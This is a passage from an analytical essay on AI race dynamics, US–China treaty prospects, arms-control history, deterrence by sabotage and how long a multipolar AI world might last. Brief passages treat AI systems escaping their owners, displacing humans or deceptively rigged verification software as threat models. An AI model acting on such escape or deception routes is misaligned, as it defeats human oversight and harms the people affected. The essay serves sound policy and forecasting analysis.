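| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
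| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them both make disaster more likely here. However, extra teams reduce the danger when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that cut corners. Information about rivals' progress also adds to the danger, since a leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to skimp on safety.

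These percentages describe what happens when each team acts alone. They aren't forecasts, because nobody knows what µ or *e* is for real AI developers. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging teams, and making agreements that let everybody move away from the equilibrium. Mergers would also reduce the number of competitors, so this way of making the race safer would make a multipolar world less likely.

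### Does more danger bring more restraint?

Later models disagree about this, mostly because they make different assumptions about what a state can achieve by holding back.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the most pessimistic version, defining a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Any state that pauses while its rival continues becomes less secure, so in the model every state cuts safety to the minimum. However, the formula has no term for catastrophe, so we can't use it to judge whether fear of one would change what states do.

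Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, accounts for the risk of catastrophe and still finds that it doesn't deter anyone from racing. Suppose China will race whatever happens, and there is a 20% chance of disaster whether or not the United States joins in. If a disaster would take 100 off the American payoff, the expected loss is 20 whether the United States races or not. If it would take off 1,000, the expected loss is 200 either way. Because the loss is the same for both choices, it doesn't affect the decision, and the United States races to avoid coming second. Tan concludes that even "warning shots", meaning disasters that fall short of destroying everyone, would not slow the race.

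The risk cancels out only if it is the same whatever a state does. If American racing raised the chance of disaster from 20% to 30%, the United States' expected loss would grow by 100, which might well be more than winning is worth. Tan also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing and that the race has already begun. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for a race that has not begun, in which restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan proposes legal liability for unsafe deployment and an agreement to share the winnings.

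*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful about states. In its model, a racing state runs a 15% risk of catastrophe and a pausing state runs none. If catastrophe is five times as bad as victory is good, the expected loss from that risk is three quarters of the value of victory. If states think catastrophe is bad enough, both prefer to pause whatever the other does. If they think it is somewhat less bad, they pause only if they trust each other, as in the first game above. If they think it is less bad still, they race, or the leader pauses while the follower tries to overtake it.

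Two of their other results are less encouraging. Racing is most tempting when the rivals are almost level, and when they are confident that superintelligence is possible. American and Chinese models are now only months apart, and AI's recent successes have probably made both governments more confident. Roussel and colleagues themselves say the room for a moratorium currently appears limited, but they expect it to grow as fear of AI spreads. (Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.)

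#### Restraint without a treaty

Most of these models have states or companies make one big decision, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and the risk of disaster grows as the leading firm's AI gets further ahead of that research. A disaster ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, the firms always race. When it is moderate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Patience and faster safety research also favour restraint.

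When firms restrain themselves in this model, the leader gets a limited distance ahead and then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. The result is two equally capable firms with no treaty or common rules binding them, so someone could reasonably expect this outcome and still forecast a multipolar future.

Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. So transparency helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas it usually does harm in Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*, because the teams in that model never get to respond to each other. AI developers do respond to each other's releases, so Fudenberg and Koh's result seems more relevant to the real race, as long as a lead of a few months isn't decisive.

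### Why pessimists expect cheating

An AI agreement would need inspectors to find things that are easy to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes keeping every cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, in monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. A secret uranium enrichment plant would be far more expensive and much harder to disguise. Better algorithms would let developers build more capable AI with the same chips, so an agreement would also have to restrict research, which people can do almost anywhere.

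In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a small tamper-resistant processor that would sit beside each AI chip and produce statements about the chip's use that other countries could verify. Inspectors might examine one device in every thousand in detail. If somebody slipped 1,000 compromised devices into the supply, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. A single compromised device would almost always escape detection, and Aarne and Petrie warn that one may be enough to steal a powerful model from the monitored system.

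Distrust makes every gap in verification more serious. Before the September 2026 summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted to talk about AI because it feared Beijing was getting ahead. They also expected tighter American controls on Chinese AI whatever the talks produced. Americans have reasons for doubt too. *Local detours on a narrow path* argues that Chinese regulators may lack the independence, power or incentives to enforce national law consistently, let alone an international treaty.

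Private companies also make limits harder to agree, because they build most frontier AI but don't sign treaties. In March 2023, more than 30,000 people, including prominent AI researchers, called for a six-month pause on training the largest models, but the leading companies did not pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

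### Why optimists think a deal is possible

The optimists' main argument is that losing control of AI would hurt everyone, including the state that won the race. Leaders of AI companies increasingly say so too. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead rival American developers, soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists asked the American government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics reply that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

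It's unclear how much this changes. A company's support for slowing down *if everyone does* reveals something about its payoffs that makes the first game more plausible than the prisoner's dilemma. The company can keep racing in the meantime without contradicting itself.

Optimists also point to chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialized ones that very few companies can make. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find most of the existing chips through sales records, power consumption and whistleblowers, and inspectors could follow new ones from the factory. Tracking chips would address much of the objection about small clusters, but less of it as algorithms improve and more factories open.

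Their third argument is that rivals cooperate after a scare. Most respondents to the CFR survey expected a serious AI accident to make governance more coherent, while Tan's model implies that an accident would change nothing. Past treaties give us some evidence about this.

### What earlier treaties achieved

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a good example of fear leading to agreement. Within ten months, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. The three powers left out underground tests, largely because they couldn't agree on inspections, and kept testing underground for decades. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

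So the treaty succeeded in that its parties kept it, but it hardly slowed the arms race. In 1996, negotiators finished a treaty banning *all* nuclear tests. The United States signed but never ratified it, and it has never entered into force. Even so, North Korea was the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2024, which suggests that an agreement can influence behaviour without being legally binding.

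The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 did more to limit the number of competitors. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine countries have them. American and Soviet protection also helped, by giving many countries less reason to build a bomb. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, North Korea left, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member.

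An AI treaty like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would stop new countries from reaching the frontier but let the United States and China keep competing. Forecasters who expect such a treaty should predict fewer competitors, but shouldn't assume that the leading ones will stop competing.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the pessimists' strongest example. It bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed contaminated meat. Russia didn't admit to the programme until 1992. This closely resembles the game in which secret racing is worth 5, since the Soviets believed the weapons were valuable and thought nobody could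 prove they were cheating.

Optimists' favourite example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Every country has joined it, and they have phased out nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A few companies made most of these chemicals, substitutes were becoming available, and members restricted trade with countries that did not join. Cheating could also be detected. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

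| Agreement | Could others detect cheating? | How much was cheating worth? | Did the parties comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Yes | Little, because underground tests were legal | Yes |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Often, through inspections | A lot to a few states | Mostly |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Rarely | A lot, according to Soviet planners | The Soviet Union didn't |
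| Montreal Protocol | Yes, from the air | Little, once substitutes existed | Almost entirely |

AI has few suppliers, as did the CFCs covered by the Montreal Protocol, but a small team can do important research out of sight, as with the weapons banned by the Biological Weapons Convention. The biggest difference from CFCs is that a country that gives up superintelligence has no substitute for it, whereas refrigerators worked nearly as well without CFCs. The record therefore supports narrow limits on things that others can see, such as very large data centres, much more strongly than it supports a complete halt.

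It also shows that crises can produce agreements quickly, contrary to what Tan's model implies, but that these agreements are often weak. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments adopted a convention requiring countries to warn each other about nuclear accidents, but they didn't agree to stop building reactors.

### Two proposals for a US–China agreement

Two groups have written detailed plans for an agreement led by the United States and China.

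Scher and colleagues work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Their agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow, so the limit would keep new models well below today's frontier. People could keep using existing AI. The United States and China would govern the agreement together, independently check each other's compliance, and persuade or pressure other countries into joining.

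The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that it would give up the American lead in AI, sacrifice some benefits and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that the political will doesn't exist. Their case centres on a 10% chance of human extinction. Many experts consider that figure about right, and MIRI's researchers regard it as unacceptable even if the true risk is no higher. The 10% figure is a reason to want an agreement, but it isn't evidence of how likely one is.

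In *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026), the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. Under this "Plan A", developers publish all their AI research, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. The two countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's computing power if the other broke the deal.

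Plan A reduces the payoff for cheating in several ways. Open research makes secret projects easier to notice, and also makes them less valuable, since a cheat starts from what everybody already knows. The threat to data centres means a side caught cheating could lose the hardware it needs to race. Plan A also shares the gains from AI widely, much as Tan recommends. The obvious danger is that one side might attack because of a false alarm.

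Plan A would put far more developers at the frontier than there are today, but rules would bind them all, so it wouldn't count as a multipolar future here. Larsen and colleagues describe it as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", so neither proposal should count as evidence that its authors expect a deal.

### The diplomacy of 2026

American and Chinese officials talked about AI more in 2026 than ever before. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, as the Chinese foreign ministry announced in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They held the first round in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

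Xi then visited Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists two results on AI: a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The channel resembles the convention that followed Chernobyl, except that governments agreed to it before a disaster. The channel doesn't limit what anybody may build. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that, by mid-November, neither side had publicly explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

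Part of the problem may be organizational. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither government has an institution with both the technical ability to test AI models and authority over national security. Diplomats could therefore agree on a rule that no institution in either government is equipped to apply.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has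 explained how this will work. Compliance would also be hard to check, because even a human who approves every recommendation within two seconds is technically involved.

In the same week, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent insisted that American developers must keep their lead and that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These positions are consistent, but they suggest that the American government wants to prevent accidents and win the race rather than limit the competition.

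Wider efforts have gone no further. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, promising to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing in some cases. The call sets no common limit on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

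None of these efforts to cooperate is binding. The dialogue and the incident channel are political commitments, the Shenzhen understanding is spoken, according to Bessent, the Paris Call is voluntary, and Guterres made an appeal. The chip restrictions have legal force, but one competitor imposed them on the other.

### What forecasters expect

Metaculus has two very similar questions about a US–China treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) requires both countries to be parties, while *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* requires them to sign. Both appear in Metaculus' collection *Forecasting AI Futures*, which supplies the latest figures in the table.

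| Question | Date of forecast | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party to a treaty | October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Party to a treaty | July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Party to a treaty | August–October 2025 | 16% | 25% | – |
| Treaty signed | January 2025 | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| Treaty signed | August–October 2025 | 26% | 40% | 50% |

Some of the gap between the two questions makes sense, because a country can sign a treaty and never become a party to it, as the United States did with the full nuclear test ban. American ratification normally takes two thirds of the Senate. But the gap in the forecasts for 2035 fell from about 30 points at the start of 2025 to 15 points later that year, and it's hard to believe that forecasters had become so much more confident in the Senate. The change is more likely noise, since few people answered either question. The first had 22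 forecasters by late 2025, and the second had 19 in January and 26 by late 2025.

Both questions also set a low bar, since a treaty that only monitored AI development would count, even if it let everyone race. Scott Alexander's 40% chance of a well-designed US–China pause looks very optimistic beside these figures, because it concerns a much stronger agreement. But his deadline is the point of no return, which might come well after 2035.

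If half of the treaties these forecasters have in mind really limited frontier AI and the parties kept them, the chance of an effective agreement by 2035 would be about 13% on the first question and 20% on the second. Coordination would then lower an estimate of a multipolar 2035 by between an eighth and a fifth. One-half is a guess, and the history of arms control could justify a lower figure.

The forecasts also predate the diplomacy of 2026. The new dialogue and incident channel make a treaty somewhat more plausible than it was in 2025, because negotiators now have a place to start. But another year has passed without a treaty, which alone would reduce the 16% for 2030 to about 12 or 13% if the yearly chance were constant. The tighter chip controls and Trump's opposition to global regulation also point to a lower number, so there is little reason to put the chance of a treaty by 2030 much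 above the old forecast.

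## How long would a world of competing AI powers last?

A treaty, a war or an outright victory could end the competition by 2060, even if each is unlikely by 2030. So someone can be nearly certain that several AI powers will be competing in 2028 and still doubt that the competition will last. Zoe L, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, took roughly this view in June 2026, saying that fierce competition seemed quite likely in the short term but that the likely long-term outcomes were a dominant winner or more cooperation.

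### Three exits and one yearly chance

The competition can end in three ways. One actor may win, whether a state, a company or an AI system that has escaped its owners. The actors may merge or bind themselves to common rules. Or there may be a catastrophe, such as a war that leaves nobody able to build advanced AI.

A catastrophe for humans doesn't always end the competition, though. If AI systems push humans aside and keep competing with each other, the world is still multipolar, because AI systems count as actors too.

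The earlier example of a 2% yearly risk uses the simplest model, in which the yearly chance *h* of leaving the multipolar state by any of these exits stays constant. The chance of still being in that state after *t* years is then e^(−*ht*). For small *h*, this is almost the same as multiplying the yearly chances of staying.

| Yearly chance of exit, *h* | After 3 years | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 100 years | Average duration |
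|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 82% | 61% | 14% | 50 years |
| 5% | 86% | 61% | 29% | 0.7% | 20 years |
| 10% | 74% | 37% | 8% | Under 0.01% | 10 years |

Each exit has its own yearly chance, and *h* is their sum. Suppose the chance is 1% for a winner, 0.5% for an agreement and 0.5% for a catastrophe. The chance that the competition has ended after 25 years is then 39%, with about 20% for a winner and 10% for each of the others. Someone who swapped the figures for a winner and a catastrophe would expect the competition to last just as long but would worry much more about how it ends.

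The forecasts in earlier sections give a rough idea of *h*. Metaculus's 33% for a singleton by 2050 is about 1.6% a year, and the guess of 13–20% for an effective US–China agreement by 2035 is 1.4–2.2% a year. The two overlap a little, since a strong enough agreement could itself be a singleton, but together they suggest an *h* of 2–4% a year before counting catastrophes.

### Where the model goes wrong

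The yearly chance probably isn't constant. If AI research becomes automated, a short lead could suddenly become decisive, so much of the risk may fall within a few years. Suppose *h* is 1% for five years, 15% for the next five and 1% after that. The competition then has a 95% chance of lasting five years, a 45% chance of lasting ten and a 39% chance of lasting 25. A constant 3.8% a year also gives 39% after 25 years, but it gives 68% after ten. Two forecasters could therefore give the same probability for 2051 while differing by 23 percentage points for 2036.

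The yearly chance could also fall if defence became much easier than attack. Assadi gives an extreme example in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*: in tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of each other's reach. If *h* starts at 2% and halves every ten years, the yearly chances add up to only 0.29 over all of time, and the competition has a 75% chance of never ending, compared with zero if *h* stayed constant.

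Being unsure about *h* also makes lasting competition more likely than it would be if *h* were known to equal its average. If Hana thinks 2% and 10% are equally likely, her chance of competition lasting 25 years is the average of 61% and 8%, or 34%. If she were sure *h* was 6%, it would be only 22%. If competition does last 25 years, that is evidence for the 2% figure, which she should then consider 88% likely.

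Finally, the model has no way back. A winner's empire could break up, or the parties to a treaty could abandon it. If *r* is the yearly chance of returning to competition, the chance that the world is multipolar after *t* years is

*r*/(*h* + *r*) + *h*/(*h* + *r*) × e^(−(*h* + *r*)*t*).

With *h* at 2% and *r* at 1%, the formula gives a 37% chance that the world is multipolar after a century, compared with a 14% chance that it stays multipolar throughout. The probability that the world is multipolar on a given date can therefore be much higher than the probability that it stays multipolar until then. The formula leaves out extinction, after which competition could not return.

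### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom considers it "more likely true than not" that a singleton will eventually form. His main evidence is that people have organized on larger and larger scales over history, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now also regional alliances and global institutions. If this trend continues, the last step is a single organization at the top. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI could help to create one. So could a disaster, as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

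Assadi replies that the same history has a simpler pattern: no state has ever ruled the whole world. The trend towards larger units is also less steady than it looks from the list, since the United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. And some technologies make central control harder, as Bostrom himself says of cryptography.

A better argument for the hypothesis doesn't need the trend. Bostrom suggests that a singleton with good enough surveillance and mind control could stop any challenger from ever emerging, which would make *r* zero in the model. If competition always has at least some fixed yearly chance, however small, of producing such a permanent singleton, one will eventually emerge unless a catastrophe comes first.

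The argument fails if singletons fall apart or if *h* falls fast enough. Assadi points out that even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time left before Earth stops supporting life. It's hard to be confident either way about institutions that nobody has seen. Assadi gives the example of someone in the year 600 wondering whether one state would ever control the whole Middle East and North Africa. That person would have considered the Persian and Byzantine empires, the obvious candidates, and missed the rise of Islam.

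The singleton hypothesis matters very little for a forecast about 2050. Societies took thousands of years to grow from bands to nation states, so even if that trend were perfectly reliable, it would give almost no information about the next 24 years.

### Can rivals keep each other in check?

Small differences in growth rates compound. If two equal economies grow at 10% and 5% a year, the first is ten times as large as the second after about 50 years. If AI raises those rates to 100% and 50%, this takes only about eight years. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1% to about 15%, and that a similar acceleration could take a country that has 15% today to, say, 95%.

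But other countries might accelerate at nearly the same time. Britain's lead shrank as Germany and the United States industrialized, and Britain never came close to ruling the world.

A poor country can also be very hard to conquer. By Assadi's figures, North Korea has an economy about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but it has far more than a twentieth of the political influence because it has nuclear weapons and could shell Seoul. A coalition with 5% of the world's output might hold off one with 95% in the same way. So the growth argument depends on whether nuclear deterrence survives. If only one country learned to block nuclear missiles, it might be able to conquer the world without being much richer than the others.

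*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that this will happen quickly. Citing work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, it argues that military strength depends mainly on having many weapons such as drones, and that slow progress in robotics may hold back their manufacture. Undermining a rival's nuclear forces might also require a very large lead in AI, and rivals who are behind have ways to prevent such a lead, such as stealing the leader's model. AI companies' computer security is generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 means being able to resist the most determined states.

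#### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals could also sabotage the leader's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If any state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, the others sabotage it, first with covert operations and cyberattacks, then by bombing its data centres as a last resort. Each state expects this, so none makes the attempt. Such a world would still be multipolar, because no state dominates and the states hold back out of fear rather than under common rules.

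The threat only works if rivals know when to carry it out. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than Hendrycks and colleagues admit. A state may miss signs of a rival's progress and act too late, or misread them and attack a harmless data centre.

*Against racing to AGI* adds that better security could make the standoff more dangerous. If AI systems fix the bugs in a project's software and guards keep saboteurs out, rivals may be able to threaten it only with missiles. Deterrence would also weaken over time, because algorithms and chips keep improving and a state may eventually no longer need a large data centre that others can find and destroy. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford is sceptical of the whole scheme.

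Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would let a rival turn its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage each other with or without a plan, and that the right measures could turn that temptation into a stable deterrent. This is a good reply to people who would rather avoid the threats, but it doesn't show that the deterrent would last. Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades anyway.

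Deterrence can make the competition last longer while also making a catastrophe more likely. To illustrate with invented numbers, it might cut the yearly chance that one power wins from 4% to 1% but raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic war from 0.5% to 1.5%.

| After 25 years | Without deterrence | With deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Still competing | 32% | 54% |
| One actor has won | 60% | 19% |
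| Catastrophe | 8% | 28% |

If deterrence didn't raise the chance of war, 69% of these futures would still be multipolar after 25 years. It's unclear which set of numbers is closer to the truth, because a state that expects to lose everything might start a war even without a doctrine of deterrence.

History is only a rough guide, because past great powers didn't expect one of them to get permanently ahead within a few months, and AI powers might. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing*, a review of research on world politics, finds that more wars happen in multipolar periods, but that they are more likely to be civil wars and small conflicts than wars between great powers. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who mainly fears a great-power war over AI.

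### Could AI systems merge or bind themselves?

Rivals often fight because neither can trust the other's promises. Assadi gives the example of two countries that agree the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving the first country 60% of the disputed resources, but nothing would stop it from using its share to demand more the next year.

AI systems might be able to solve this problem. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes work by Andrew Critch and others on programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. If each can verify what the other will do, they can make deals that two humans couldn't. Rivals might also build machines together to enforce their agreements. In the strongest version of this view, which Assadi attributes to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably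 act as one. A multipolar world run by such systems might end almost as soon as it began. StanislavKrym, another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, expected "Consensus-1" instead of a lasting multipolar world. In the *AI 2027* scenario, Consensus-1 is an AI that American and Chinese AI systems design together to replace themselves.

Assadi isn't convinced. If future AI systems are huge neural networks like today's, a rival may learn little from the code about what they will do, just as you can't tell from a brain scan whether somebody will keep a promise. Joint engineering is risky too. In 2015, the Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to write software for checking nuclear warheads during disarmament. The software had to look harmless to expert readers but secretly let a country cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead,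 so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

Technology for proving honesty may therefore improve alongside technology for faking it. Owners may also refuse to let their AI systems hand control to a joint system, so such a handover is much more likely if AI systems are already in charge.

### How bad would it be?

How long a multipolar world would last is a separate question from whether it would be good to live in. Competition could do permanent damage even if it were brief, and it could be fairly harmless over a long period if everyone could defend themselves with few resources.

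*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how competition could lead to disaster without a war or an AI takeover. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well mainly because they depend on them. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that insist on human workers and close human oversight lose to firms that don't. Wages fall, and people lose influence as workers and customers. A state that gets its taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. The companies can also use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the process harder to stop.

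In the milder version, people stay rich but lose their say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI do what its designer intends wouldn't be enough to prevent either outcome.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in this story hardly fight back. The story includes only feedback loops that make matters worse, whereas real societies also have loops that slow change, such as protest movements and new political coalitions. The objection seems right for the early stages, when people can still strike and vote out governments. It's less reassuring later, because a strike does nothing to a company with no human workers. Jedlička also expects the resistance itself to cause serious social conflict.

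Competition has forced changes on people before. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, Assadi notes, but farming fed more people per acre, so farming societies won the fights over land, though nobody chose this for humanity. Assadi calls a future that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen an "evolutionary future", and thinks that a world government, strong coordination or a strong defensive advantage could prevent it. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, it is at least as likely as their all being missing. Someone who thinks each has a 40% chance of coming about, given that the previous ones have not, should put the probability of an evolutionary future at no less than 0.6³, or about 22%. To get that minimum below 1%, each would need a chance of about 80%.

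Good values can also put an AI at a competitive disadvantage. In a talk recorded in Schaeffer's *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (2025), Joseph Carlsmith distinguished this disadvantage from the resources needed to make an AI safe. An AI that refuses to lie will lose some business to one that is willing to, even if making it honest took no extra resources.

#### The forum poll

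In June 2026, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) asked Effective Altruism Forum users whether multipolar worlds will "compete away >90% of net value that would otherwise be preserved". Voters placed themselves on a scale from disagreement to agreement, and some published their reasons.

Paolo Bova leaned towards pessimism because, in most models of AI races, strategic behaviour destroys most of the future's value, at least in the worst cases, and players cut corners on safety even when they bear much of the risk themselves. He thought that AI systems competing for their own goals would probably be worse than governments, though they might also coordinate better. Dawn Drescher agreed as strongly as the scale allowed, because enormous suffering seemed much more likely in a multipolar world and much worse than losing 90% of the value.

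Ozzie Gooen replied that halfway-reasonable powers could have smart AI systems negotiate for them. Gooen still expected humanity to settle for a future less than a tenth as good as the one Gooen would consider best, but attributed this to people wanting different things rather than to there being several powers. PipFoweraker objected to the word "will", arguing that bad outcomes in a multipolar world aren't inevitable.

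At least one vote partly reflects how long the voter expects a multipolar world to last, not just how bad competition would be. Zoe L slightly disagreed with the statement after averaging a competitive short term with a long term in which the competition is over. Somebody who thought competition would be terrible but brief could vote the same way as somebody who thought it would be permanent and fairly pleasant. The middle of the scale is also ambiguous. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, a report on a later round of polls by the same research group, warns that it couldn't distinguish neutral voters from unsure ones.

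The statement also needs a comparison with the dangers of a single power. Bova pointed out that a single power could lock in mistakes that lose most of the future's value, and *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists stagnation and ruthless infighting among the other dangers of having one organization in charge. Suppose a good singleton would preserve all of the future's value, a bad one none, and a multipolar world 10%. Someone who gave the singleton less than a 10% chance of being good should still prefer the multipolar world.

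## How much of the spread is real disagreement?

Some of the spread is real disagreement, since forecasters who answered the same Metaculus question about a singleton gave probabilities from under 17% to over 74%. But moderate disagreements about AI can produce a gap that large, because several things have to go a certain way for the world to be multipolar on a given date, and differences about each of them multiply.

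### How moderate gaps become large ones

Suppose transformative AI arrives in 2035 and we want the probability that several powers are competing without binding rules in 2050. We can write it as the product of the probabilities of three events, each conditional on the earlier ones. The forecasters Ivan and Julia and their numbers are made up.

| Chance that | Ivan | Julia |
|---|---|---|
| No actor dominates in the first few years after 2035 | 70% | 80% |
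| The rivals don't agree on binding rules in those years | 40% | 85% |
| The competition then lasts until 2050 | 50% | 70% |
| All three happen | 14% | 48% |

To see which input matters most, we can give each forecaster the other's figure for one input and leave the rest alone.

| Input swapped | Ivan's 14% becomes | Julia's 48% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | 16% | 42% |
| Agreement | 30% | 22% |
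| Duration | 20% | 34% |

Agreement makes the biggest difference in both columns. Julia's answer is 3.4 times Ivan's, the product of factors of 1.14 for domination, 2.13 for agreement and 1.4 for duration. On a logarithmic scale, which turns the product into a sum, agreement accounts for 62% of the gap, duration for 27% and domination for 11%.

This result depends on the inputs. Ivan and Julia are 45 points apart on agreement but only 10 points apart on domination. In the earlier example, Gita and Eva gave 34% and 82% to nobody dominating. If Ivan and Julia were that far apart on domination, it would matter slightly more than agreement.

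One belief can also affect several inputs. Growiec and Prettner (2026) argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that even if people build several transformative AIs at once, differences in intelligence would probably compound as the AIs gained computing power and improved themselves, until one might dominate. Someone who finds this convincing should lower both the first and third inputs, and will end up further from Julia's estimate than a disagreement about the first few years would suggest.

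Multiplying probabilities can also hide disagreement. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, imagine two people in 1997 forecasting whether North Korea would have nuclear weapons within ten years. One thinks the country has a 20% chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 90% chance of getting the bomb. The other puts these chances at 90% and 20%. Both forecast 18%, although they disagree widely about both probabilities. So if every published estimate of a multipolar future were close to 40%, that wouldn't prove that the forecasters agreed.

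### What happened when forecasters argued about AI

No one seems to have published a study of why people disagree about multipolarity. The closest studies are about AI risk and AI progress, and it's not obvious how many of their findings carry over.

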